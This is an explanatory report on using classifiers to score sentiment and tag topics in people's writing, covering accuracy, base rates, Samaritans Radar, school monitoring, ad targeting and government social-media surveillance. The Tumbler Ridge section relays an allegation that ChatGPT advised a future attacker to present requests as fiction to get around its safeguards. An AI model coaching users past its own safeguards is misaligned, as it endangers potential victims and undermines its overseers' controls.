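The scoring is also cheap. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) had 59 models sort 1,000 short posts about academic research into five categories, including sarcasm. The best low-cost models agreed with the reference labels 97% to 99% of the time, and several could sort 50,000 posts for a few dollars. But two AI models wrote the posts, and Haman kept only those on which three strong models, including the same or newer versions of the two that wrote them, all agreed, so these agreement rates apply to clear cases. A small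 model that runs on an ordinary computer got only 4% of the hardest sarcastic posts right, which matters to a council that wants to keep residents' letters off other companies' servers.

### The tone of the words and the state of the writer

All three methods rate a text, but people often read the rating as a fact about its author. *Temporal Patterns of Happiness and Information in a Global Social Network*, an early study that scored Twitter posts by word, warned that "we quantify only how people appear to others". It also acknowledged that word scores are unreliable for a text as short as a sentence, and relied on very large collections to average out the errors. A monthly chart of the average mood of all the council's letters is therefore easier to defend than a score in one resident's file.

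*Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window* (Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, 2019) compared the emotion words in young adults' Facebook posts with how the same people said they felt when asked at intervals through the day. In four studies, neither predicted the other. When the researchers simulated much larger samples, relationships did appear, but they ran in the wrong direction in three of six models. Human judges' ratings of how emotional the posts were did consistently predict how the writers felt, so the posts held some information about mood that the word counts missed.

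Better readers than a word list still struggle with finer distinctions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 Americans to upload 729 of their own social media posts and mark which of 27 emotions, or none, each post expressed. Other people and five language models then guessed the answers. The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect:

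$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The language models averaged 0.40. People of the author's own age group, gender and race averaged 0.32, and people who differed on at least two of these averaged 0.28. With 27 emotions to choose from, guessing "annoyance" for "anger" counts as a mistake, so a simple positive-or-negative score would do better. Still, the result undermines the usual safeguard of having a clerk check the machine's score, since the clerk is also a stranger to the author and would probably guess worse.

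*The CareVirtue Digital Journal for Family and Friend Caregivers* describes an online journal for people who look after a relative or friend with dementia. Caregivers picked an emoji for their mood as they posted, and word-based scores of their entries rose roughly in line with the emoji. The two lowest moods were the only ones the scores could not distinguish, which limits their use for finding the people who feel worst. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* reports that, over longer periods, the sentiment of a person's posts has correlated only weakly to moderately with their answers to emotion questionnaires.

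### Irony, quotation, grief, dialect and translation

The word list fails on the widow's letter because the letter is ironic. Language models have improved at detecting irony, but in a 2024 benchmark described in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*, they still did worse than classifiers trained specifically on sarcasm.

Software can also mistake quoted words for the writer's own. A resident who reports that a neighbour shouted "I'll burn your house down" has not threatened anyone, though the report contains a threat. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) examines software that makes this mistake with people who quote hateful remarks to answer them. It proposes teaching the software the distinction, but warns that some people will quote abuse to spread it.

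Grief is hard to score because people often write warmly about someone who has died. In the study by Li and colleagues, it was one of the few emotions on which human readers who resembled the writer matched or beat the language models.

Accuracy varies even between dialects of English. Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *BESSTIE*, trained nine models to tell positive from negative Google reviews. The average F1 score was 0.94 for Australian English, 0.86 for British and 0.64 for Indian. They also found that the choice of test texts can make a tool look more accurate than it is. One small model averaged 0.96 when separating one-star from five-star reviews, but 0.79 when separating two-star from four-star reviews. Letters to a council are probably more like the second group, since most people who write about a missed bin collection don't have extreme feelings about it.

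Some residents will write in other languages, and the cheapest approach is to translate their letters before scoring them. Wiśniewski and Czudy (*Beyond Semantics*, 2026) had three small language models translate Reddit comments from English into five European languages and back, then ran emotion classifiers on the results. The average F1 score fell by only about 3 to 5 points, and a one-way translation should lose less than a round trip. Telling the models to preserve emotion made almost no difference. Results can be much worse with other languages and tools. Wiśniewski and Czudy cite a 2023 study in which Google Translate failed to keep the emotion in over half of its English-to-Chinese translations.

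### Tools that leave their home data

Developers often test a distress classifier on texts from the same collection that trained it. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained classifiers on 35,556 posts to detect signs of depression, anxiety and stress. The three models they could test fairly had F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.88 on new posts from the same collection, but only 0.30 to 0.33 on Reddit comments. Labelling every comment "normal" would have scored about 0.22.

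Part of this collapse comes from the test. The Reddit comments were labeled with emotions, and the researchers counted sadness as depression and anger as stress, so a classifier could lose points for correctly labeling an angry person as not stressed. The models' confidence also became unreliable, differing from their accuracy on Twitter posts by about 50 percentage points on average. A confidence threshold chosen on one kind of text can therefore correspond to a quite different accuracy on another.

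*A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar fall with patient interviews. A classifier with an F1 score of 0.95 on its own set of Chinese interviews scored 0.27 on a second set and between 0.13 and 0.45 on a third, depending on how severe a case had to be to count as depression. The second set had only 36 people, so its exact score means little, but the classifier did much worse on both other sets than on its own.

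Large language models may cope better with new material. *DepressLLM* (2025) presents a model adapted to detect depression in people's accounts of their lives. On a public set of clinical interviews it reached an AUC of 0.92, meaning it scores a randomly chosen depressed person above a randomly chosen non-depressed person 92% of the time (chance would be 50%). With a stricter definition of depression it reached 0.88, while GPT-4.1 without adaptation reached 0.875. But clinical interviewers ask about mood, and someone writing about a damp flat may mention it only briefly or not at all.

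Further training on local examples helps a great deal. When Pall and Yadav trained their models on 625 labelled Reddit comments or 286 labelled tweets, average AUC rose by 0.22. A council could label that many of its own letters in a few days, but finding enough letters from people in crisis would take much longer because such letters are rare.

### Fifty letters in ten thousand

Suppose 50 of the month's 10,000 letters come from people in crisis, a base rate of 0.5%. The council's tool has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, which would be excellent on unfamiliar text.

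The tool flags 90% of the 50 letters, which is 45, and misses five. It also flags 5% of the other 9,950, which is about 498. The clerk receives 543 flagged letters, and only 45 of them are from people in crisis, so precision is about 8%. For a base rate $\pi$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.005 \times 0.90}{0.005 \times 0.90 + 0.995 \times 0.05} \approx 0.083$$

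False alarms far outnumber the real cases because the 5% applies to a group 199 times as large. A vendor could honestly report a far higher precision for the same tool, about 95%, by testing it on 250 crisis letters and 250 ordinary ones. It would flag 225 of the crisis letters and about 12 of the ordinary ones. Overall accuracy is also misleading. The tool classifies about 95% of the council's letters correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would classify about 99.5% correctly.

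The council can move the threshold. The recall and false positive rates below are invented, and the last column uses the earlier assumption of two minutes per letter.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 98% | 15% | 49 | 1 | 1,493 | 3% | 51 hours |
| Low | 90% | 5% | 45 | 5 | 498 | 8% | 18 hours |
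| High | 80% | 2% | 40 | 10 | 199 | 17% | 8 hours |
| Very high | 60% | 0.5% | 30 | 20 | 50 | 38% | 3 hours |

Going from the second row to the fourth reduces false alarms by 448 people but misses 15 more people in crisis. The calculation doesn't determine whether that is a good trade. To make half the flags correct while keeping 90% recall, the council would need a false positive rate of about 0.45%, one-eleventh of the tool's.

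A tool with 8% precision can still be useful. This one lets a clerk find 45 of the 50 people in 18 hours of reading instead of 333. If a flag only means that a clerk reads the letter today instead of in three weeks, the 498 people flagged by mistake lose nothing, and some get their bin complaints resolved sooner. If a flag sends a police officer to the door or adds "possible mental illness" to a file, the tool harms about eleven people for each one it finds.

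The software would also probably wrongly flag the same gloomy or blunt writers again and again, while most people would never be flagged. If errors were independent instead, a resident who wrote every month and was never in crisis would have a 46% chance of at least one flag in a year.

### Facebook's news feed experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds to find out whether emotions spread online. Adam Kramer, a researcher at the company, and two colleagues published the results. A program used a word list to count a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word. By that rule, "I am not having a great day" is a positive post. Almost half of all posts counted as positive and about a fifth as negative.

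The software then dropped a share of friends' positive posts from some users' feeds and a share of negative posts from others'. For control groups, it dropped posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, and slightly more negative words. The pattern reversed for people who saw fewer negative posts. These effects are tiny, and the study measured them by counting emotion words. Kross and colleagues found that such counts don't track how Facebook users feel, so the experiment is better evidence of a change in people's vocabulary than in their mood.

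The researchers did not ask users whether they wanted to take part. They argued that Facebook's data policy, which every user accepts when opening an account, amounted to informed consent, and they noted that no researcher had seen any text. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, wrote that the data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out, though as a private company Facebook had no obligation to follow the US rules on human subjects. The argument that no researcher read the text addresses only one kind of harm, because the software still sorted people's posts by emotion and decided on that basis whether their friends would see them.

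### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014, Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in emotional distress, launched a free Twitter tool called Samaritans Radar. Anyone could sign up to have it scan the tweets of people they followed for words and phrases that suggested someone was struggling. When it found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support.

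The people whose tweets it scanned received no notice and gave no consent. Many objections came from people with mental health problems who used Twitter for mutual support. They feared that users would censor themselves and that bullies could sign up to learn when a target was at a low point. Samaritans suspended the tool on 7 November, after nine days, then apologised and deleted the data.

The UK's data protection regulator examined the case, and a blog post, Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015), reproduces its letter to the charity. Samaritans had argued that it was not legally responsible for the data, and told users that "all the data is public, so user privacy is not an issue". The regulator disagreed on both points. It reasoned that an email from Samaritans carries more weight than the original tweet, especially since the tool flagged people who were not in distress. According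 to media reports, 4% of alerts were genuine. The charity had spent a year on the tool and tested it on many people, but most of them were connected with the project.

The regulator concluded that the tool risked causing distress and was unlikely to comply with the law. It had received no complaint that anyone had suffered damage in those nine days, so the case is stronger evidence of a serious risk and a bad process than of injury.

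### Alerts in schools and at work

Thousands of American school districts run software that scans what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm or violence. Students can't close these accounts in protest. For the Associated Press report *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, Lurye (2025) obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, where a program called Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 came from homework. One student said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

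If a third of the alerts were worth raising, Gaggle's precision in Lawrence was about four times that of the council's tool. That is respectable for rare events, but "worth raising" is a lower bar than "in crisis", and nobody knows how many troubled students the software missed. The harm depended mostly on how adults responded to the alerts. In Tennessee, classmates teased a 13-year-old girl about her tan and called her Mexican, and she answered with a joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother said police strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment.

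In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations. Some of these examinations may have saved a child's life, but a lawyer quoted by Lurye said that many children remember them as traumatic.

Employers can buy comparable software for staff. Some products chart the mood of internal messages, and others rate how warm or impatient a call-centre worker sounds. The EU bans most emotion recognition at work, but only when it uses biometric data such as voices and faces, so the ban doesn't cover typed messages. If these scores affect their pay, workers have strong reasons to try to raise them. A call-centre agent can learn to say "absolutely" and "happy to help" while feeling miserable, and the better agents get at this, the less the score reveals about how any of them feels. An employee whose messages are scored may stop telling colleagues in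 writing that the workload is unbearable.

### People reached in time

Supporters of monitoring say it saves lives. Officials in Lawrence say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In a letter to US senators, Gaggle (2021) described cases in which schools stepped in after an alert. In one, the software intercepted explicit videos that a man tried to email to an 11-year-old girl, and police opened an investigation. That case is persuasive, but it involved filtering an outsider's messages rather than scoring a child's mood.

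The company has also claimed to have saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that Gaggle designed the measure itself and keeps the workings of its software secret. Supporting the claim would require comparing these students with similar students whose schools had no such software, because some of the children would have survived anyway, and a teacher or friend would have noticed others. The software may still have saved some lives. Saving even one might justify a great many unnecessary conversations with a school counsellor, but it is harder to say how many arrests it would justify.

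### The flag at Tumbler Ridge

The most serious recent failure followed a correct flag. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, the victims were the attacker's mother and half-brother, five students and an educator. The attacker then died, apparently by suicide.

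OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, says automated systems had flagged conversations describing scenarios of gun violence. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that staff considered telling the police and decided against it. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" the company required for a referral. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for catching banned users had missed.

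The classifier flagged the account, but the people who reviewed it used criteria that were too strict. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police today, because it had since relaxed its criteria to account for the fact that someone planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon and a date to a chatbot. Nobody can know whether a police visit in June would have prevented the attack the following February.

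A lower bar for police referrals would also catch more innocent people. If one user in ten million is planning a massacre, a system that wrongly refers only 0.01% of the rest will refer about 1,000 innocent people for each attacker. Many of them will be novelists, frightened teenagers or people making dark jokes. But a referral need not lead to an arrest, and after eight deaths, few people in Tumbler Ridge are likely to think 1,000 brief checks are too many.

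The case also involves generated text. The Winnipeg Free Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) relays a magazine's allegation that ChatGPT discussed weapons with the attacker and suggested presenting requests as fiction to get around its safeguards. The magazine did not describe its sources. If the account is right, ChatGPT was helping the attacker get around its safeguards, and OpenAI's reviewers, a separate control, had the evidence to raise the alarm.

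## Tagging people by topic, for advertisers and for governments

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's software flagged conversations and its staff then closed an account, so a label on some text led to a judgment about a person. The same often happens with topic tags, though much less dramatically. The tag "parking" describes a letter, but somebody can store it beside the writer's name, combine it with the tags from that writer's other letters and treat the result as a description of the writer.

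### From the letter to the letter-writer

Each tag is meant to get a letter to the right department, but the software keeps the tag afterwards in a table, with the date and the resident's account number, in case a clerk needs to find the letter again. At 10,000 letters a month, the table has 600,000 rows after five years. Anyone who can sort the table by account number can see what each resident has written about over those years, or list the 50 residents who complain most.

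An aide in the US Congress recently took this step with a few lines of code. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) relays a newspaper's account of Caucus Pulse, a program that the aide, who works for Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, built largely with Anthropic's model Claude. It went through 114,647 posts in about six weeks, most of them by House members and journalists. Besides flagging posts with racist attacks on Jeffries, it logged which members had defended him, which produced a list of people. Jeffries' office said he was unaware of the program and had used nothing it wrote. Little was at stake because politicians post to be noticed, but the same code would run on any list of accounts.

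Adding up tags can also reveal something that no single letter does. Suppose 5% of the city's residents are Muslim and the council never asks about religion. Over three years, one account collects the tags "Friday parking", "weekend burials" and "school absence". Streets near a mosque fill up at Friday prayers, Muslims traditionally bury their dead quickly, and Eid often falls on a school day. Suppose, then, that Muslim residents are five, four and three times as likely as other residents to collect these tags. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the odds that the resident is Muslim ($M$) once the council holds all three tags:

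$$\frac{P(M \mid t_1, t_2, t_3)}{P(\text{not } M \mid t_1, t_2, t_3)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{3} \frac{P(t_i \mid M)}{P(t_i \mid \text{not } M)} = \frac{1}{19} \times 5 \times 4 \times 3 = \frac{60}{19}$$

Odds of 60 to 19 are a probability of about 76%. The parking tag, the strongest of the three, would have raised the probability only from 5% to 21% by itself.

Each tag is a proxy, an innocuous feature that stands in for another because the two often occur together. All three tags are accurate and none names a religion, so an official reviewing the council's list of permitted labels would probably approve them all. Making a guess from these tags takes only a spreadsheet, whereas the guesses about the nurse in section 2 needed a language model to read his prose.

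The formula assumes that the tags are independent within each group, and real tags often aren't. The ratios are also invented. Even at 76%, about one in four people with this pattern are not Muslim, and one of them may be a man who lives next to the mosque and can't get out of his drive on Fridays.

### Interests that advertisers can buy

Advertising companies have kept tables like this for years. Facebook assigns interests to its users based on what they do, such as the pages they like and the ads they click. An advertiser picks interests from a menu, and Facebook shows the ad to people who have them. This is usually harmless and sometimes welcome. For example, a fishing tackle shop can reach anglers without learning their names, and the anglers see fewer ads for things they don't want.

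Some of the interests concerned religion, health, politics or sexual orientation. In *Facebook Use of Sensitive Data for Advertising in Europe*, Cabañas and colleagues (2018) collected interests from volunteers who had installed a browser extension and picked out the potentially sensitive ones. They then used Facebook's ad-buying tool to estimate how many users in each EU country had at least one. The ten most popular sensitive interests covered 60% of EU Facebook users on average. The 500 most popular covered 73%, or about 40% of all EU citizens. In every member country, they covered at least two-thirds of users. Going from ten interests to 500 added only 13 percentage points, so a longer list would probably not have added many more people.

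A follow-up, *Does Facebook Use Sensitive Data for Advertising Purposes?* (2019), put the worldwide figure at 67% of users, or 22% of all citizens, and found higher exposure in rich countries. It also reported that the EU's new data protection law had a negligible effect on Facebook's use of these labels in Europe.

A "potentially sensitive" interest label does not always reveal a sensitive trait. A user whom Facebook labels as interested in Judaism may be Jewish, study theology or have once liked a museum's page. In 2019, the Pew Research Center asked 963 American Facebook users to look at their own lists of interests. Three-quarters had not known the lists existed, 59% said theirs described them at least somewhat accurately and 27% said it did not. Advertisers can tolerate that error rate because a wasted ad costs a fraction of a cent.

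The labels do more damage if they leave the advertising system. Cabañas and colleagues estimated that an attacker could identify people with a sensitive interest for as little as €0.015 each. The attacker would buy an ad aimed at that interest and get people who clicked on it to enter their details on a web page. The attacker never sees Facebook's table of users and their labels, but everyone who arrives through the ad has the targeted label.

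A government could buy the same ad. In July 2018 the Guardian reported that Facebook had labelled about 65,000 Russians as interested in treason. Facebook said it had included the topic for its historical significance, and removed it. The label was presumably an accident of a system that turns any popular enough subject into an interest. It would be harmless to a reader of spy novels in Denmark, but Russia prosecutes people for treason on thin evidence. A Russian officer could have looked for suspects by buying an ad aimed at people with the label, though nobody has shown that one did.

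Meta, Facebook's parent company, went further in January 2022 and removed targeting options connected with health causes, sexual orientation, religion and politics, such as "chemotherapy", "same-sex marriage" and "Jewish holidays". Meta said the options had reflected people's interactions with content rather than their personal characteristics, which is also true of the council's parking tag. The change made crude targeting harder, but an advertiser who can no longer choose "World Diabetes Day" can try targeting people interested in sugar-free baking. Meta also kept a tool that finds people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. If a clinic uploads a list of its patients, the tool can find similar people without anyone naming a disease.

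Conversations with chatbots now provide better material for tagging people by topic than likes do. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see, though at first not in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Somebody who chats about hiking may get ads for boots. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It matches the ads to the topic of the conversation.

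Meta said it would not use conversations about topics such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to choose ads, and OpenAI said it would keep ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. These rules are sensible, but they rely on another classifier to recognise sensitive conversations. A request for salt-free recipes counts as a conversation about food, yet it lets a low-sodium soup advertiser reach people with high blood pressure without knowing anyone's diagnosis.

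Each of these ads does little harm, and many people prefer relevant ads to irrelevant ones. The larger risk comes from the table of tags behind the ads, which its owner could later sell, lose or be forced to give to the police.

### Governments that read posts

Governments can sort people's posts by topic for surveillance as well as advertising. In February 2025, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that it attributed to China, whose users had been debugging code for a social media monitoring tool. According to the summary in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, the tool was meant to identify human rights demonstrations and pass the results to the Chinese authorities. The operators also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and translate protest announcements. Under a rule that considered only ChatGPT's output, the debugging would have counted as ordinary programming help, because the monitoring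 tool sorted the protesters.

Such help isn't hard to get. For the same study, two researchers sent ChatGPT 55 plain-language surveillance requests in spring 2026, and it gave substantive answers to 33 of them (60%). They wrote the requests to cover many kinds of surveillance, so 60% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT complies in general.

Language models also find material for censors. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 texts, apparently built to have a language model mark sensitive content. TechCrunch could not establish who had built it. One of the examples was a business owner's complaint about local police extorting entrepreneurs. A keyword filter would struggle to catch such a complaint, which need not contain any banned words, but a language model can recognise what it is about. A tag used this way can harm the writer even if it never reaches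 their file, because the post is removed.

#### Visas and vendors in the United States

In the United States, the monitoring that has come to light has mainly targeted immigrants. On 6 March 2025 the State Department launched "Catch and Revoke", an initiative to cancel the visas of students it accused of "pro-Hamas" activity. Later that month, according to the timeline in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*, the department told consular officers to review the social media of all student-visa applicants. *Stop the Chill* (2026), a policy paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recounts that the department had also announced it would use AI to examine the accounts of students who already held visas. According to Duke Law's summary, the government reportedly revoked more than 300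 student visas in the first half of 2025 without alleging any crime.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, also bought software. The tracking project lists a $30 million award to Palantir, a data analysis company, in April 2025 for a surveillance platform called ImmigrationOS. In October, *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* (Schwenk, 2025) reported that the agency had bought monitoring software from Zignal Labs, which also supplies the Pentagon and the Israeli military. By December ICE was asking private contractors how they would run a round-the-clock monitoring program, according to Techdirt's *How ICE’s Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025). In one call for bids that year, ICE asked for analysis of "behavioral and social media sentiment (i.e., positive, neutral, and negative)".

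Documents published in December 2026 by the Christian Science Monitor and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, describe the plan in more detail. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that ICE wanted contractors to watch "all social media activities" in real time, on platforms from Facebook to Pinterest, and to supply daily reports of "negative references to ICE". Contractors can build profiles of the people who post, and these can include their locations and deleted messages, according to *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026). *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (YAC News, 2026) adds that the agency hired the company Amivero on an order worth up to $8.19 million. These accounts establish what ICE asked for and that it placed an order, but not how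 many people the contractors have profiled or what happened to them.

ICE says the monitoring is meant to identify "potential threats and dangerous activities" that could disrupt its work. People do threaten immigration officers, and a police force that ignored threats posted in public would be negligent. But collecting criticism is a poor way to find threats. Suppose people write 100,000 negative posts about ICE in a day and ten contain a real threat. A report of all negative references would have a precision of 0.01% as a threat detector, but could have a precision close to 100% as a list of critics. It is hard to see why an agency interested only in threats would ask for such a report.

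For the people on that list, as for those whose illness or religion software guesses correctly, a more accurate classifier is more dangerous.

This kind of monitoring isn't limited to one political party. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a covert US Postal Service program used AI tools in March 2021 to follow right-leaning accounts on Parler and Telegram that discussed protests against lockdowns and 5G masts.

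#### What the courts have decided

The most advanced case concerns deportation. After a two-week trial, a federal court in Massachusetts ruled on 30 September 2025 that officials had a policy of arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizen students and academics who took part in pro-Palestinian protest. It found that the policy was meant to deter such speech and violated the First Amendment. According to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a page by the Knight Institute, which brought the case, the judge set the policy aside in January 2026. An appeals court suspended one part of the remedy, a "sanction" meant to help the plaintiffs' members challenge changes to their immigration status, and the appeal is awaiting argument.

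The trial is strong evidence about the policy but weaker evidence about the software. A Homeland Security official testified that analysts had worked through more than 5,000 names, many of them from Canary Mission, a website listing people its operators consider hostile to Israel. Activists had compiled that list, and government staff then researched the people on it one at a time. Classifying people by opinion therefore doesn't require AI, but AI lets an agency get through more people. The analysts described at the trial were still limited by their working hours.

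In July 2026 a judge in Washington temporarily blocked a State Department policy, finding that it had probably targeted people for protected views and for work on content moderation, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*. By early September Judge Noël Wise had ruled for a group of student journalists who had challenged the threat of deportation for speech, according to Legal Insurrection (2026), a conservative legal blog.

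Three unions, which represent car workers, communications workers and teachers, have sued over the monitoring. They allege that the government uses AI to watch the posts of every visa holder and permanent resident in the country. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case, as EFF (2026), which represents the unions, announced. The ruling does not establish that the allegations are true, because a judge must assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' factual claims are correct, as the unions pointed out in EFF's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The government disputes that it is watching all of the unions' members, and neither side's account has been tested at trial.

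#### A supplier that refused

Companies that supply the models can turn down this work, though they may be penalized for it. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in a statement that February that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, and that the government can buy many such records without a warrant. This is the argument about the three council tags, applied on a national scale. The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

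The two positions differ mainly over what counts as "surveillance". If analysts buy location records and ask a model to sort the people in them by interest, a lawyer may see a lawful purchase followed by classification. Anthropic's restriction covers the result, whatever the task is called.

### Whether people fall silent

An ICE document tells people they can opt out of the monitoring by not posting, according to *ICE social media monitoring faces First Amendment lawsuit* (Krištopaitytė, 2026). Some people appear to have done so. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful speech because they fear the consequences.

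The three unions surveyed their members. beSpacific's *Labor Unions, EFF Sue Trump Administration to Stop Ideological Surveillance* reproduces some of the results, which cover only respondents who knew about the program.

| Union | All aware respondents who changed their online activity | Aware noncitizens who did |
|---|---|---|
| United Auto Workers | Over 60% | Over 80% |
| Communications Workers of America | Over 30% | Over 40% |

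Members most often reported changing their activity around criticism of the Trump administration. Some also went to fewer rallies or avoided publicly associating with their union, and one did not report stolen wages, according to EFF. The student journalists' lawsuit describes noncitizen reporters who removed their names from articles or resigned from the newspaper.

These numbers come from plaintiffs who needed to demonstrate harm. Frightened members had more reason to answer the survey, and people tend to be poor judges of what they would have posted otherwise. The gap between citizens and noncitizens is more informative, because both groups answered the same questions and the noncitizens, who risk deportation, reported more change. Neither percentage measures how much anyone cut back, since a member who deleted one post counts the same as one who closed every account.

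Studies of actual behaviour avoid this problem and find smaller effects. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the scale of the agency's internet surveillance. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) used 32 months of data to compare monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after that date. Views had been rising, but then suddenly dropped by 20% to 30%, depending on how the drop is measured, and kept declining. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2017) examined Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. Searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government fell by a few percent.

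Neither study had a control group that never heard the news, which would be hard to find. Some of the drop on Wikipedia may also have happened because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had raised interest in terrorism just before. Posting under one's own name while holding a visa is less private and riskier than reading an encyclopedia, so the effect on such posts could well be larger than 30%, but no study of this quality has measured it.

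Even when the chilling effect is modest, a count of the people harmed by monitoring should include those who censor themselves. Suppose an agency monitors a million people, flags 1,000 of them and takes action against 100. If 5% of the million stop writing about politics, 50,000 people are harmed, and at least 49,000 of them were never flagged. Improving the classifier doesn't help these people, because they are reacting to the monitoring itself and don't know how accurate it is. A government that announces AI screening but never switches it on might silence nearly as many.

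### Sorting the answers to a consultation

Governments can use the same technique to understand what people tell them. When a British government department plans a new rule, it usually publishes a consultation that anyone can answer. Thousands of people may respond in free text, and officials or contractors then spend months reading the responses and sorting them into themes. The government's AI team built a tool called Consult for this work. A language model reads the responses and proposes a list of themes, officials correct the list, and the model then assigns each response to the themes that fit.

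The Scottish Government used Consult in 2025 on a consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which drew more than 2,000 responses. Consult's assignments matched those checked by human experts with an F1 score of 0.76. Later that year, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for about £240, although experts then spent more hours checking the result.

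Totals can be much more accurate than individual tags, even when the F1 score is only 0.76. Suppose 600 of 2,000 responses really mention safety. The tool finds 456 of them, misses 144 and wrongly adds 144 others. Precision and recall are both 76%, so F1 is 0.76. The tool's total is 600, which is exactly right, although it tagged 288 responses wrongly. The misses and wrong additions cancel out in the total. That is enough for the department, which wants to know how many people raised safety and doesn't care which ones.

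The tool's errors cancel out in the total only if misses and false additions roughly balance. If the tool tends to miss safety worries expressed in slang or broken English, the total comes out low and the people who wrote them lose influence on the rule. Officials can check for this by reading a sample, as they did in Scotland. Human coders also disagree with each other, and one who is tired after many pages of complaints about lip fillers may do worse than 0.76.

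If the department filed the same tags under people's names, none of the errors would cancel out. The file would describe 144 people who had never mentioned safety as worried about it, and omit 144 who had mentioned it.

The council can therefore run the same model on the same letters in two very different ways.

| | Tags on letters | Tags on residents |
|---|---|---|
| Stored under | A case number | The resident's account |
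| Kept | Until the department closes the case, then only monthly totals | For years, with every earlier tag |
| Who acts on the tags | The team that answers the letter | Any office with access, including those that license taxis or investigate fraud |
| Question the table can answer | How many people wrote about damp in March? | Who keeps writing about damp? |
| Effect of a 3% error rate | Some misdirected letters and slightly wrong totals | False entries in individual files |

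The most important factor is whether a tag is attached to a letter or to a person, because that determines whether proxies can build up. The second is how long the council keeps the tags, since three tags that together reveal a person's religion reveal little if each is deleted after a month. The severity of the worst outcome depends on who acts on the tags. A housing officer who learns that a tenant often writes about damp may send a surveyor, while a landlord with the same information may decline to renew the lease.

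The second column also has legitimate uses. If a resident has reported the same damp bedroom six times, somebody should notice, and only a table organised by person will show the repeated reports. The council could get most of that benefit by linking letters about the same open case and deleting the link after the surveyor's visit. It would have to do this deliberately, because office software generally keeps everything by default.

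Sorting the responses to a government consultation can also become a way of tagging people. Departments usually ask respondents for a name or an email address, so a file that sorts answers by theme can identify every respondent who opposed the minister's plan, until someone deletes those details.

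## Ranking who gets attention first

A topic tag may go unused for years, but a ranking affects people as soon as staff start working from it. If staff can get through only part of the work, the ranking determines who waits. When a council ranks residents' letters about housing repairs, a low-ranked letter about damp may go unread until the damp has spread to the next room or the family has moved out. Because the council hasn't refused anything, the resident has no decision to appeal.

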